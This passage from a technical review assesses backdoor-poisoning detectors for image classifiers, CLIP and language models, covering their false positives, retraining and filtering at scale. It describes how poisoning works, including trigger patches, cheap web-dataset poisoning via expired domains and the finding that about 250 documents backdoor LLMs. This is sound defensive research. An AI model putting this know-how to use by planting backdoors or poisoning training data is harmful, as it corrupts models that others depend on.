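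PSBD has the opposite mismatch, usually flagging fewer clean images than its percentile implies. *CBD* (2023) describes a similar problem for a detector that classifies whole models. The detector is calibrated on a few clean models trained on the defender's small validation set, but the models it inspects were usually trained on more data. The calibration statistics may therefore vary too much and make the threshold too conservative, so the method optionally treats the largest ones as outliers.

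When classes differ in size, the class balance of the trusted set also seems to affect detection, although Lin and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. On a 50-class subset of Tiny ImageNet, they report FPRs of up to 31.2% for BadNets, apparently with a balanced trusted set. When the trusted set had the same class proportions as the training data, the FPR was at most 4.7%, but the TPR fell, to 85.7% in the worst case.

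Adding the trusted images to the training set with their correct labels could repair the guarantee, and it also makes class-normalised SPC fairer. If the trusted images come from the same source as the clean samples and the training procedure treats all samples alike, the model cannot distinguish the two groups, so their scores are exchangeable again. Any later step that the defender fits to the suspect samples alone would break this exchangeability. SCR's search for a shared shift is such a step, which is why SCR depends on its class screen. Lin and colleagues did not test this repair.

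*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) uses the same condition, treating a departure from exchangeability as a sign of poisoning. It offers a proof that an effective attack is always detectable. However, overfitting or a different camera could also make suspect data differ from the trusted data, so an alarm would not by itself prove an attack.

### Which clean samples are lost

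A limit on the overall FPR still allows one class to lose a much larger share of its clean samples. If a dataset has *K* classes of equal size and all the false positives fall in one of them, that class loses a share *K* × FPR of its clean samples. With ten classes, an FPR of 5% can remove half of the clean samples in one class. With 200 classes, the same rate could remove all the clean samples in ten classes.

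Hou and colleagues found such an imbalance on clean test images, where SCALE-UP flagged far more of the target class than of the others. For training sets, Li, Pal and Lin and their colleagues give only totals, but one of Lin and colleagues' results allows a calculation. They ran SCALE-UP on a version of MNIST in which the target class was a hundred times the size of each of the other nine, so it made up about 91.7% of the clean images. SCALE-UP flagged 84.3% of all clean images. Even if these included every image from the small classes, at least

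(0.843 − 0.083) / 0.917 ≈ 83%

of the target class must have been flagged. If they included none, the share was 92%.

Other detectors may lose more clean samples from the small classes instead. Lin and colleagues suggest that STRIP does, because clean images from rare classes can also give unusually steady predictions. They warn that an unrepresentative trusted set could also make RPP's false positives uneven, especially for underrepresented groups. They do not count the clean samples lost in each class for either detector.

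A defender can limit the share of clean samples lost in every class by setting a separate conformal threshold for each, but each class then needs its own trusted images. A 5% limit requires at least 19 trusted images per class, and a 1% limit requires at least 99, or 19,800 for 200 classes. The 30 per class that SCR uses would support a limit no lower than 3.2%. SCR reaches a nominal 1% limit only by assuming that the trusted scores follow a normal distribution.

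Losses within a class are harder to see. SCALE-UP tends to flag images with dark objects, and PSBD probably flags images that are hard to classify. Suppose 2% of a street-scene dataset is night photographs and the detector flags them all. They add only two percentage points to the FPR, but the cleaned dataset has no night scenes. The papers do not break down false positives by type of image, so this risk is inferred from how the scores work. Before deleting anything, a defender should compare the flagged share across classes and look at a random sample of the flagged images.

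### Running a detector on an unpoisoned set

The most direct way to measure these losses is to run the whole procedure on unpoisoned data. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, SCR removed no images, TellTale flagged about 620, and ASSET flagged about 18,500. Li and colleagues give no such count for SCALE-UP or PSBD, and Pal and colleagues give none for SCALE-UP or MSPC, so the figure of 12,200 images in the first table is still an estimate.

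It might seem that a defender could use the number of flagged images to tell whether an attack took place. Poison raises that number by

*N*·ρ·(TPR − FPR),

which comes to about 330 images for SCALE-UP at 1% poisoning. But SCALE-UP's FPR on CIFAR-10 varied from 20.5% to 29.0% between attacks in the tests by Li and colleagues, a difference of about 4,200 clean images. An increase of 330 would disappear in that variation.

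The losses of clean images add up when cleaning is routine. Suppose a company cleans 100 datasets of 50,000 images each, and an attacker has poisoned 1% of one of them. At the rates in the first table, SCALE-UP would remove about 450 poisoned images and 1.22 million clean ones, or roughly 2,700 clean images for each poisoned one.

A useful test needs a trusted dataset similar in size and content to the real one, and the same network, training schedule and threshold. The defender should repeat it with several seeds and record how many clean samples are lost in each class. A few hundred trusted images are probably too few to train a comparable model, and *CBD* faces a similar problem with its calibration models. A public benchmark is easier to obtain, but the FPR may differ on the defender's own data.

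## Removing flagged samples and retraining

TPR and FPR measure how well a detector separates poisoned samples from clean ones, but cleaning is meant to produce a safe and accurate model. To check whether it does, a tester deletes the flagged samples, trains a new model from scratch on the rest, and measures its ASR, its accuracy on all clean test images, and its accuracy on clean test images of the target class.

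### Three controls

Yang and colleagues did this for SCR and compared the result with three controls:

- **Random removal** deletes as many samples from each class as SCR did, but picks them at random.
- **Perfect removal** deletes every poisoned sample and nothing else.
- **Fully clean** training uses the original dataset from before the attack.

| Dataset | Training data | Overall accuracy | Target-class accuracy | ASR |
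|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Random removal | 94.58% | 92.55% | 93.56% |
| | Perfect removal | 94.87% | 95.26% | 1.11% |
| | SCR | 94.61% | 92.95% | 0.54% |
| | Fully clean | 94.97% | 92.80% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Random removal | 74.34% | 74.78% | 66.52% |
| | Perfect removal | 74.62% | 89.89% | 0.20% |
| | SCR | 74.75% | 86.33% | 0.08% |
| | Fully clean | 74.54% | 87.00% | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | Random removal | 62.87% | 67.56% | 59.59% |
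| | Perfect removal | 62.98% | 88.22% | 1.12% |
| | SCR | 63.11% | 85.78% | 0.12% |
| | Fully clean | 62.96% | 82.00% | – |

Random removal leaves the backdoor working, so SCR's low ASR comes from deleting the right samples, not just from training on less data. Perfect removal shows what ASR to expect without a backdoor. Even a clean model sometimes misclassifies a triggered truck as a bird, so an ASR of about 1% doesn't mean the attack survived.

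SCR's false positives mainly reduce accuracy on the target class, so the loss is easy to miss in overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, target-class accuracy is 2.31 points lower than with perfect removal. Because the target class is one of ten, this lowers overall accuracy by 0.23 points, nearly all of the 0.26-point overall gap. On CIFAR-100, target-class accuracy is 3.56 points lower than with perfect removal, while overall accuracy is slightly higher.

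SCR also has higher target-class accuracy than fully clean training on two datasets. This is only weak evidence that cleaning improves a model, because each fully clean figure corresponds to a whole number of test images (82.00% is 41 of 50) and so may come from a single run. Perfect removal is a better baseline for SCR than fully clean training.

Random removal is a poor control for target-class accuracy. If an attacker adds 2,500 relabelled images to a CIFAR-100 class with 500 clean ones, deleting 2,700 of the 3,000 at random leaves only about 50 clean images. To isolate the effect of false positives, a tester could delete all the poisoned images and, from each class, as many random clean images as the detector wrongly flagged there.

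### When the backdoor survives

Pal and colleagues retrained after cleaning the data with MSPC but used none of these controls. Before cleaning, ASR was above 98% in every case. The last column is calculated from their detection rates at 10% poisoning. Standard deviations over three trials are in brackets.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR after | Missed poison, share of original dataset |
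|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 88.36% | 81.35% | 0.52% (0.60) | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 88.29% | 79.28% | 3.85% (5.45) | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10, Label-Consistent | 89.36% | 83.08% | 2.59% (3.62) | 0.04% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 88.62% | 79.58% | 0.00% (0.00) | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 88.20% | 79.40% | 32.94% (46.59) | 1.21% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 53.04% | 54.09% | 0.14% (0.06) | 0.00% |
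| Tiny ImageNet, Blended | 53.16% | 53.55% | 32.41% (32.06) | 0.21% |
| ImageNet200, BadNets | 62.43% | 62.39% | 0.08% (0.03) | 0.00% |
| ImageNet200, Blended | 62.04% | 62.61% | 89.29% (1.58) | 0.65% |

Under the Blended attack on ImageNet200, MSPC flagged 93.5% of the poison, yet the retrained model still assigned 89.29% of triggered images to the target class. The missed images made up 0.65% of the original dataset, more than four times the share that Turner and colleagues needed for an effective attack on CIFAR-10. To leave at most a share *r* of the dataset poisoned, a detector needs

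TPR ≥ 1 − *r*/ρ,

where ρ is the poisoning rate. For *r* = 0.1%, that means 90% when the attacker has poisoned 1% of the data, but 99% when the attacker has poisoned 10%.

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images with a small white patch, then deleted a random subset of them and retrained. Retraining did not help when they deleted fewer than 80% of the poisoned images, so about 100 remaining images were enough to keep the backdoor working.

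The average ASR for WaNet on CIFAR-10 probably combines two very different outcomes, so it doesn't show what a defender who cleans the data once would get. If two of three trials give zero, the standard deviation (dividing by three) is √2 times the mean. Here that is 46.58, and the reported value is 46.59, so one trial probably ended near 99% and the other two near zero. MSPC's detection rates for WaNet also fit two good runs and one bad one.

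If a surviving backdoor is discovered later, the defender can use the images it affects to look for the poisoned samples. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that traces a model's abnormal behaviour to the training samples responsible, starting from as little as one affected test image. Retraining without those samples removed several kinds of poisoning, and the method outperformed five detectors.

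### When ASR falls because a class is missing

On CIFAR-10, MSPC discarded more clean images under BadNets (about 7,000) than under the Blended attack (4,700), but accuracy fell less, by 7.0 points compared with 9.0. The number of clean images lost therefore does not explain the drops. They are easier to explain if, as the false positive rates suggested, MSPC's errors fall mostly in one class.

The ASR figures suggest that cleaning sometimes removed nearly all of the target class. Under the Trojan attack, ASR was 0.00% in all three trials. In tests by Yang and colleagues, perfect removal left an ASR of 1.11%, and their models made far fewer mistakes. A model that misclassifies a fifth of its test images should label at least a few triggered trucks "bird", unless it has almost stopped predicting "bird". If cleaning deleted nearly every bird, the attack failed because the target class was almost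 gone from the training data. The zeros under WaNet and, by the same calculation, in two of the three Blended trials may have the same cause. Target-class accuracy would show whether this happened, but Pal and colleagues do not report it.

On Tiny ImageNet, where MSPC flagged under 1% of clean images, accuracy rose slightly after cleaning. The model before cleaning is a lenient baseline because it was trained on data that was 10% poisoned, so removing wrong labels may account for the gain.

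*IBD-PSC* also reports retraining on CIFAR-10, again without the three controls:

| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets | 92.9% | 89.3% | 0.5% |
| WaNet | 94.8% | 87.8% | 0.2% |
| BATT | 93.9% | 86.0% | 0.9% |

All three backdoors stopped working. The paper's text puts every ASR below 0.5%, but its table contradicts this. The detector wrongly removed roughly 3,000 to 3,600 clean images each time, but accuracy fell twice as far under WaNet and BATT as under BadNets. For WaNet, a likely reason is that the false positives were mainly in the target class, as they were on test images. This would not explain the drop under BATT, where the detector flagged less than 1% of clean target-class test images.

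### Alternatives to deletion

Pal and colleagues used retraining to test their detector. They do not specifically recommend it, and they leave the defender free to do something else with the flagged samples.

**Human review** can recover clean images that were wrongly flagged, at least when the attack changes labels. In a study of 48 annotators in *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), reviewers wrongly rejected 9.13% of clean images. They missed 10.8% of poisoned images when the attacker had changed both image and label, and 86% under a clean-label attack. In the example from the start, a detector flags 11,250 clean and 4,750 poisoned images. Reviewers with the lower miss rate would restore about 10,200 clean images and 510 poisoned ones. With the 250 that the detector missed, about 760 poisoned images would remain, far more than a backdoor needs. Under a clean-label attack, reviewers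 would restore over 4,000 poisoned images. Restored images therefore need a second check.

**Relabelling** flagged samples correctly would turn a poisoned truck into a cover sample and leave the label of a wrongly flagged clean image unchanged. But a model trained on the suspect data will classify the poisoned truck as a bird, so the new labels must come from people or another model. Relabelling also does nothing against clean-label attacks. Goel and colleagues do not pursue this option because corrected data are often unavailable.

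**Lower weights** keep flagged samples in training but reduce their influence. With a weight of 0.1, the 4,750 flagged poisoned images still influence the model about as much as 475 images at full weight. A weight low enough to stop the backdoor would also make the flagged clean samples nearly useless. Zeng and colleagues tested MW-Net, which learns the weights from trusted images, on CIFAR-10 with 20% random wrong labels. It raised accuracy from 70.0% to 91.2% with 100 correctly labelled trusted images, but only to 81.8% when 20 of those were mislabelled. These results are evidence about wrong labels, not backdoors.

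**Unlearning** changes the trained model to remove the influence of the flagged samples. Selective Synaptic Dampening, one of the methods that Goel and colleagues tested, shrinks the network weights that matter much more for flagged samples than for the rest. It restored correct predictions on triggered images when the defender had found only 10% of the poisoned samples, but it lowered accuracy by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100.

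The method thus tolerates missed poison, but the test does not show whether it tolerates false positives, because every flagged sample was poisoned. If most of the samples a detector flags are clean birds, the method may single out the weights that recognise birds. Goel and colleagues leave false positives to future work, and more recent work has not resolved the question. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) estimates the trigger from flagged samples and trains the model to ignore it. The paper notes that clean samples on the list may weaken the method but does not measure the effect. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) reconstructs the trigger without a list of flagged samples and then unlearns it, though its backdoor test covers only BadNets.

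**Repair at run time** has been measured with false positives. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, leave the training data and the model unchanged and correct the features of triggered inputs. One of their estimates of the trigger's effect is the average feature vector of flagged samples minus that of clean ones. If a share *p* of the flagged samples is poisoned and the others are typical clean samples, then

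average of flagged − average of clean = *p* · (average of poisoned − average of clean).

False positives make the estimate shorter but do not change its direction unless they are concentrated in one class. Performance fell by 1.22 percentage points when 10% of the flagged samples were clean, and by 4.25 points when 20% were. SCALE-UP's lists contain far more clean samples, about 71% even at a 10% poisoning rate.

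### Selecting a few clean samples

A defender can also look for a small subset that is almost certainly clean, rather than for the poisoned samples. This is easier because the defender can reject most of the clean data and still succeed.

Take a detector with an AUROC of 0.95, normally distributed scores, and a set of 45,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned images. The 1,000 or so least suspicious images lie at least 2.01 standard deviations below the clean average, and therefore 4.33 below the poisoned average. The expected number of poisoned images among them is

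5,000 × Φ(−4.33) ≈ 0.04.

To find all but one of the poisoned images using the same scores, the defender must set the threshold 3.54 standard deviations below the poisoned images' average score. This discards 89% of the clean images, or about 40,000.

The advantage disappears if some poisoned images look exceptionally clean. In Pal and colleagues' re-test, SCALE-UP had an AUROC of 0.33 against the Adaptive-Blend attack, so the images it rated least suspicious would probably include more poisoned ones than a random selection. Zeng and colleagues found that five existing ways of ranking samples also did worse than random selection against some attacks.

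Their own method, Meta-Sift, relies on the fact that a model trained on clean images predicts poisoned ones badly. Ideally it would split the dataset so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. There are too many splits to try, so it approximates the best one:

1. Train a model on all the data for one pass.
2. Train a small second network to turn each sample's loss into a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust it so that a model trained mainly on high-weight samples does badly on low-weight ones.
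3. Repeat this with several random seeds.
4. Apply random crops, rotations, flips and blur to the images, weight them with each trained pair of networks, and average the results.
5. Keep the same number of top-weighted samples from each class.

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images with no poisoned ones among them under each of twelve poisoning attacks. On German traffic signs poisoned with Narcissus, precision stayed high for selections of up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data. Larger selections are less reliable. Meta-Sift's performance degraded when Pal and colleagues used it to select 80–100% of the clean images in a BadNets-poisoned CIFAR-10 set.

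*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) first selects low-loss samples to get a subset with a higher proportion of poison, though many of the selected samples are clean. It trains a strongly backdoored model on this subset while raising the loss on the rest, then uses that model as a reference to filter the full dataset. Clean samples in the first selection are not permanently lost, because they are only used to train a model that is later discarded, but mistakes in the final filter still remove clean data.

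A thousand images are too few to replace a training set of 50,000, but they can serve as a clean reference set. When Zeng and colleagues gave a frequency-based detector 100 images chosen by Meta-Sift, it caught 88.5% of BadNets samples, compared with 89.3% with truly clean images and 44.9% with randomly selected ones. Meta-Sift could also supply the 300 reference images that SCR uses on CIFAR-10. However, it tends to select samples that its models fit easily, so the subset may contain few unusual images. A detector that relies on this subset could therefore flag more unusual clean images.

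## Image-text and language-model training data

SCALE-UP checks whether a model's predicted class stays the same when the image is altered. Image-text models train on captioned images and language models train on text, so much of the data used for today's large models has no classes. These datasets are also far larger than CIFAR-10, and an attacker may poison a far smaller share of them. A detector for such data has to compare something other than class labels and needs a much lower false positive rate.

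### Sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP

CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining) trains one network on images and another on captions, so that matching images and captions end up close together in a shared space. This contrastive learning is different from contrastive scoring. To classify a new picture, CLIP picks the nearest of several captions, such as "a photo of a banana". An attacker who puts a patch on some training images and gives them the banana caption can make CLIP match any picture with the patch to that caption.

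Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs can be enough, according to Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. They cite an estimate that an attacker could poison that share of a web-scale dataset for $10 by buying expired domains, because such datasets are usually lists of links to images. Their detector works as follows:

1. Train CLIP on the suspect pairs.
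2. Draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs.
3. For each image, find its 16 nearest neighbours among the other images and captions in the batch, and measure the distance to the 16th.
4. Compare this distance with the same measurement for each neighbour.

The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) is the average ratio:

SLOF(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ<sub>*o*∈*N<sub>k</sub>*(*x*)</sub> *d<sub>k</sub>*(*x*)/*d<sub>k</sub>*(*o*).

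Here *N<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) is the set of the *k* nearest neighbours of *x*, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the distance from a point to its *k*th nearest neighbour. If an image's 16th neighbour is 0.9 away, and each of its neighbours is 0.5 from its own 16th neighbour, the image's score is 1.8. An image scores about 1 if its surroundings are as dense as those of its neighbours.

Poisoned images share a strong feature, the trigger, so CLIP places them close together and far from everything else. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average. A poisoned image therefore usually has no other poisoned images in its batch, and its nearest neighbours are distant clean samples.

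This explanation fits the result at a poisoning rate of 10%, where a batch contains about 205 poisoned images. SLOF's AUROC fell to 0.630 with *k* = 16 and recovered to 0.9999 with *k* = 256. The explanation fits less well at intermediate poisoning rates. At 5%, a batch has about 102 poisoned images, more than enough to fill all 16 places, yet the AUROC was still 0.9987.

SLOF looks for outliers in a single model under a single condition, so it is closer to SPECTRE than to SCALE-UP. Huang and colleagues tested Cognitive Distillation, which finds the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output, but they did not test SCALE-UP. A small part is a sign of poison in ordinary classifiers, but poisoned images needed a larger part in CLIP, so Huang and colleagues had to reverse the rule. A defender with no known poison could not have discovered that the rule needed reversing. Even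 after the reversal, the AUROC was only 0.487 on a clean-label attack.

### High scores and millions of pairs

The main tests used CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images, of which 2.3 million pairs were still available. The table gives results for DAO, a refinement of SLOF that accounts for differences in the local geometry of the data. The counts and precision are calculated from the published rates.

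| Attack | Poisoned pairs | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Clean pairs flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patch, 0.01% | 230 | 0.9986 | 0.28% | 6,400 | 3% |
| Clean-label patch, 0.07% | 1,610 | 0.9706 | 11.45% | 263,000 | 0.6% |
| Photo filter, 0.1% | 2,300 | 0.9962 | 0.27% | 6,200 | 26% |
| WaNet, 0.1% | 2,300 | 0.9985 | 0.32% | 7,400 | 23% |
| Blended, 0.1% | 2,300 | 0.9988 | 0.03% | 700 | 76% |
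| Three triggers with different targets, 0.1% | 2,300 | 0.9876 | 4.30% | 98,800 | 2% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.9986, about 3,200 of the 2.3 million pairs are clean but rank above the average poisoned pair, which is 14 clean pairs for every poisoned one in the dataset. AUROC is almost the same for the patch attack and WaNet, but precision is much lower for the patch attack because it has a tenth as many poisoned pairs.

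The results also depend on the network and the dataset. With a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-50, DAO's FPR for a patch attack at a 0.1% poisoning rate was 30%. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet and then training any other network on it. On another web dataset, RedCaps, the AUROC for the patch attack at a 0.01% poisoning rate was 0.9375. In a million pairs, about 62,500 clean ones would rank above the average poisoned one, and only 100 would be poisoned.

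The researchers removed the most suspicious 10% of CC3M, about 230,000 pairs, and retrained the model. Removing this much data did little visible harm to the final model, whose accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most one percentage point. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% for the patch and from 84% to 0.5% for WaNet, but was still 9.6% for the photo filter and 15% for the three-trigger attack.

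One reason is that web data contain a lot of junk. The detector ranked placeholder images reading "this image is no longer available" among the most suspicious, and their captions still described the missing pictures. Removing such pairs improves the training data. But the models in this test classified only about 17% of ImageNet images correctly, so a subtle loss would be hard to detect. In the test with three triggers and a single target, a broader measure of image-feature quality, averaged over seven datasets, fell from 57.3% to 54.2%. Pictures of rare subjects also have few close neighbours, so the filter probably removes a disproportionate number of them.

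### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on CC3M without adding any poison and inspected the top-ranked images by hand. They found 798 similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon", more than three times as many as the poisoned pairs in the patch attack. A batch of 2,048 contains 0.7 of these pictures on average, so they look isolated for the same reason poisoned images do.

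To test whether CLIP had learned a shortcut from these pictures, the researchers searched for a pattern that would pull other images towards the cake caption. They found one that worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test images. A second pattern worked on 98.9% with a publicly released model trained on CC12M, a larger collection. As a control, they searched for patterns that would pull images towards "a photo of great white shark". The patterns from two attempts worked on 45.4% and 13.1% of images.

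The control is not quite fair, because the cake search started from one of the cake pictures, while the shark searches started from random pixels. Starting a shark search from a shark picture would be a better comparison. Still, a real shortcut is likely, because success rates were high on two separately trained models.

No attacker altered the cake pictures, so they are clean by the usual definition and flagging them counts as a false positive. But anyone who discovered the pattern could exploit it like a planted trigger, so on web data the false positive rate overstates the harm of removing flagged samples. A reviewer who looks only for signs of tampering would return these pictures to the training set. It would be better to check whether the model learns a harmful association from a group of samples. For near-duplicates like these, keeping a few copies and deleting the rest may be enough.

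### How CASCADE handles doubtful pairs

A poisoned pair whose caption doesn't fit its image, such as a picture of a deer captioned "cat", should have a low CLIP similarity score, but Chen and colleagues show that the scores of clean and poisoned pairs overlap substantially. Clean web captions can be vague or wrong, and a clean-label attack uses captions that fit. For BadNets, similarity alone had an AUROC of 0.9964, but catching every poisoned pair meant flagging 34% of the clean ones.

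The first stage of CASCADE corrects for images that would match any caption poorly. A network taken from an image-captioning model converts the image's representation into a text representation of what the picture shows. CASCADE then compares how well the image fits this generated text with how well it fits the given caption:

Δ = | sim(image, generated text) − sim(image, given caption) |.

Suppose a blurry but clean photograph scores 0.20 with the generated text and 0.18 with its own caption, while a poisoned image of a deer scores 0.32 and 0.17. The two images have nearly the same similarity to their own captions, but the difference Δ is 0.02 for the clean photograph and 0.15 for the poisoned image. This is contrastive scoring in the full sense because the detector compares a model's responses to the same image under two conditions.

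CASCADE fits three overlapping normal curves to the Δ values and sorts the pairs into three groups. It labels pairs as clean if they have a probability above 80% of belonging to the lowest curve, and it labels the 100 pairs with the highest Δ as poisoned. The rest are doubtful and go to the second stage.

The second stage uses only the captions. An attacker who wants the model to associate triggered images with "banana" tends to write many similar banana captions, so poisoned captions cluster together. CASCADE measures the average distance from each doubtful caption to the 100 captions in the suspected group. It then applies its reversed conformal rule, which limits how often it misses poisoned pairs, not how often it discards clean ones, and releases the pair as clean if the caption is unusual enough for that group.

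Most of the useful data is in the doubtful group. Models trained only on the pairs that the first stage accepted as clean averaged 30.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Adding the pairs that the second stage released raised the average to 58.2%, close to the 59.7% from training on clean data. The attack success rate was then 0.12%.

At the average FPR of 5.79%, about 190,000 clean pairs in the full CC3M would be flagged. The rate was higher for the clean-label attack (11.5%) and for BadCLIP (15.4%), in which the attacker optimises the trigger in CLIP's embedding space. When Chen and colleagues designed a trigger that made images resemble the target class and also varied the captions, the FPR reached 11.4%.

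Their comparison of CASCADE with DAO is unreliable. They report a lower average FPR at full detection for CASCADE, 5.79% against 7.85%. But seven of the rates they print for two other detectors, ABL and SafeCLIP, match those of Huang and colleagues to the last digit, although Huang and colleagues measured them at a TPR of 95% and at lower poisoning rates. The figures for DAO on BadNets also contradict each other. An FPR of 2.06% at full detection implies an AUROC of at least 0.979, but the table gives 0.953.

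CASCADE would probably struggle with much rarer poison. In the WaNet test, 0.5% of the pairs were poisoned, and the suspected group of 100 contained 92 poisoned pairs and eight clean ones. If 0.01% were poisoned, a fiftieth as much, the same cut-off would catch the same eight clean pairs but only about two poisoned ones. The lowest rate tested was 0.3%. CASCADE does tolerate some clean pairs in the suspected group. When the researchers filled 80% of a group of 50 with clean pairs, the AUROC stayed above 0.90 for seven of eight attacks. But if nobody has poisoned the data, all 100 suspected pairs are clean, and the second stage looks for captions that resemble theirs. Chen and colleagues do not report how many pairs CASCADE removes in that case.

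### Rewording instead of brightening

Text has no brightness, so a detector has to change the words. *RAP* (2021) describes an early method for text classifiers that inserts a specially trained rare word into each input. The word lowers the classifier's confidence in the target class for clean texts but hardly affects texts with a trigger. Like SCALE-UP, the method relies on a model that has learned the backdoor and on a class label.

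Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, need neither. Their method, NETE, masks about 10% of the words in a text and lets a model fill the gaps, several times over. An ordinary language model such as GPT-2 then measures how probable each version is:

*d*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*=1</sub><sup>*N*</sup> log *p*(*x̃<sub>i</sub>*),

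where *x* is the original text, *x̃<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*th reworded version and *N* is the number of versions. Suppose a clean sentence has a log probability of −30 and its reworded versions average −42, so *d* is 12. A sentence with the meaningless word "cf" in the middle might start at −55 and average −58, for a *d* of 3. NETE flags texts whose score, computed from such differences, is below a threshold.

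Peng and colleagues found smaller changes for poisoned texts with four kinds of trigger: rare words, fixed sentences, unusual syntax and an imitated literary style. They describe this as greater robustness to rewording. A simpler explanation is that triggers make a text awkward, and replacing words in an awkward text lowers its probability only slightly. If so, NETE detects strange writing, whether or not it would plant a backdoor, and could also flag dialect, poorly translated text and lists.

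*DetectGPT* (2023) uses the same difference as NETE to recognise machine-generated text. Such text sits near a peak of the model's probability, so it loses a lot of probability when reworded, more than human writing does. In a dataset that mixes the two, NETE may therefore rank ordinary human text as more suspicious than machine-generated text.

A closer analogue of SCALE-UP would reword a prompt and check whether the backdoored model's answer changes. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier detector of this kind on translation data. It did worse than random selection, flagging 40% of the poisoned samples and 54% of the clean ones with a rare-word trigger, and 13% and 38% with a syntactic trigger. Unlike a classifier's label, a translation can change in many harmless ways. ONION,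 which looks for words whose removal makes a sentence more fluent, found all the rare-word triggers but also flagged 77–85% of the clean samples.

Their own detector, RFTC, instead compares each stored response with the answer that a small model from a trusted source gives to the same prompt. It marks a sample as suspicious if any sentence in the stored response shares too few word sequences with that answer. It then groups the suspicious responses by vocabulary, treats the loosest group as clean and removes the others. RFTC found 96–99.8% of the poisoned samples, with a reported FPR of 0.0%.

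The attacks in these tests suited the method because every poisoned response contained a fixed phrase such as "Get out of my way!". If an attacker varied the wording, the poisoned responses would be less tightly grouped. The grouping rule could also remove clean responses that resemble each other, such as standard refusals or legal notices.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Companies often fine-tune an existing language model on their own examples. The original model has not trained on those examples, so the defender already has a second model for comparison. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) use this comparison in *Localize-and-Detect* to audit whole models rather than single samples. The attacks they study have no trigger phrase. The attacker picks one kind of task, such as writing verse, and adds examples whose answers all mention, say, a certain country. The model then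 learns to mention that country whenever it writes verse.

Their audit has two stages:

1. Give both models prompts from 141 tasks and measure how much their next-word probabilities differ. Keep the three tasks with the largest differences.
2. For each of these tasks, collect answers from both models. Raise an alarm if a new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

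The second stage is needed because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model. On most poisoned models, the task with the largest difference was not the poisoned one. The full audit identified the poisoned task in 45 of the 53 models where the attack worked, and flagged one of 30 clean models.

In that clean model, the cause was the phrase "make sure". The model had learned from harmless examples to summarise dialogues, and it used the phrase in 74% of its summaries, while the base model used it in none. Another clean model, trained to turn tables into sentences, used the word "record" in almost every answer. The audit's criteria could not distinguish either expression from planted content. Comparing a model with its base reveals what fine-tuning introduced, but someone still has to decide whether it is harmful.

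Both stages help limit such errors. When Sun and colleagues skipped the first stage and tested all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. When they instead dropped the comparison with the base model's answers, 96 of 430 tests on clean models raised an alarm, up from none with it.

Training settings can cause false alarms too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed the model's weights. The detector flagged two of six clean models because they had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms.

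An alarm about a model does not identify the samples to delete. The defender could search the training data for the reported word, but the search may miss poisoned samples or find only clean ones. In one poisoned model, the attacker's answers named various Central American countries, but the audit reported the word "shiny", which appeared in only three of the ten poisoned examples. After the false alarm over "make sure", the same search would have found only harmless summaries.

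### What 250 documents mean for filtering

Language models train on so much text that even a tiny percentage of it is a huge number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that larger models nevertheless take about the same number of poisoned documents to attack as smaller ones. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack did not work.

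The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.00016% of its data. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

If documents average 1,000 tokens, the training set contains 260 million of them. A filter that caught all 250 poisoned documents could flag only 250 clean ones if half of the flagged documents were to be poisoned, which is an FPR of about one in a million. To confirm a rate that low, a tester would need to run the filter on about three million clean documents without a false alarm. At an FPR of 1%, the filter would flag 2.6 million clean documents, too many to review by hand.

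Precision matters less if the defender simply discards everything the filter flags. Losing 1% of the text would probably do little harm if the losses were spread evenly, though a filter that targets strange writing would take much more from some dialects and subjects. The filter then mainly has to catch enough poison. If 100 surviving documents are harmless, as in these experiments, and the attacker inserts *M*, the filter needs

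TPR ≥ 1 − 100/*M*.

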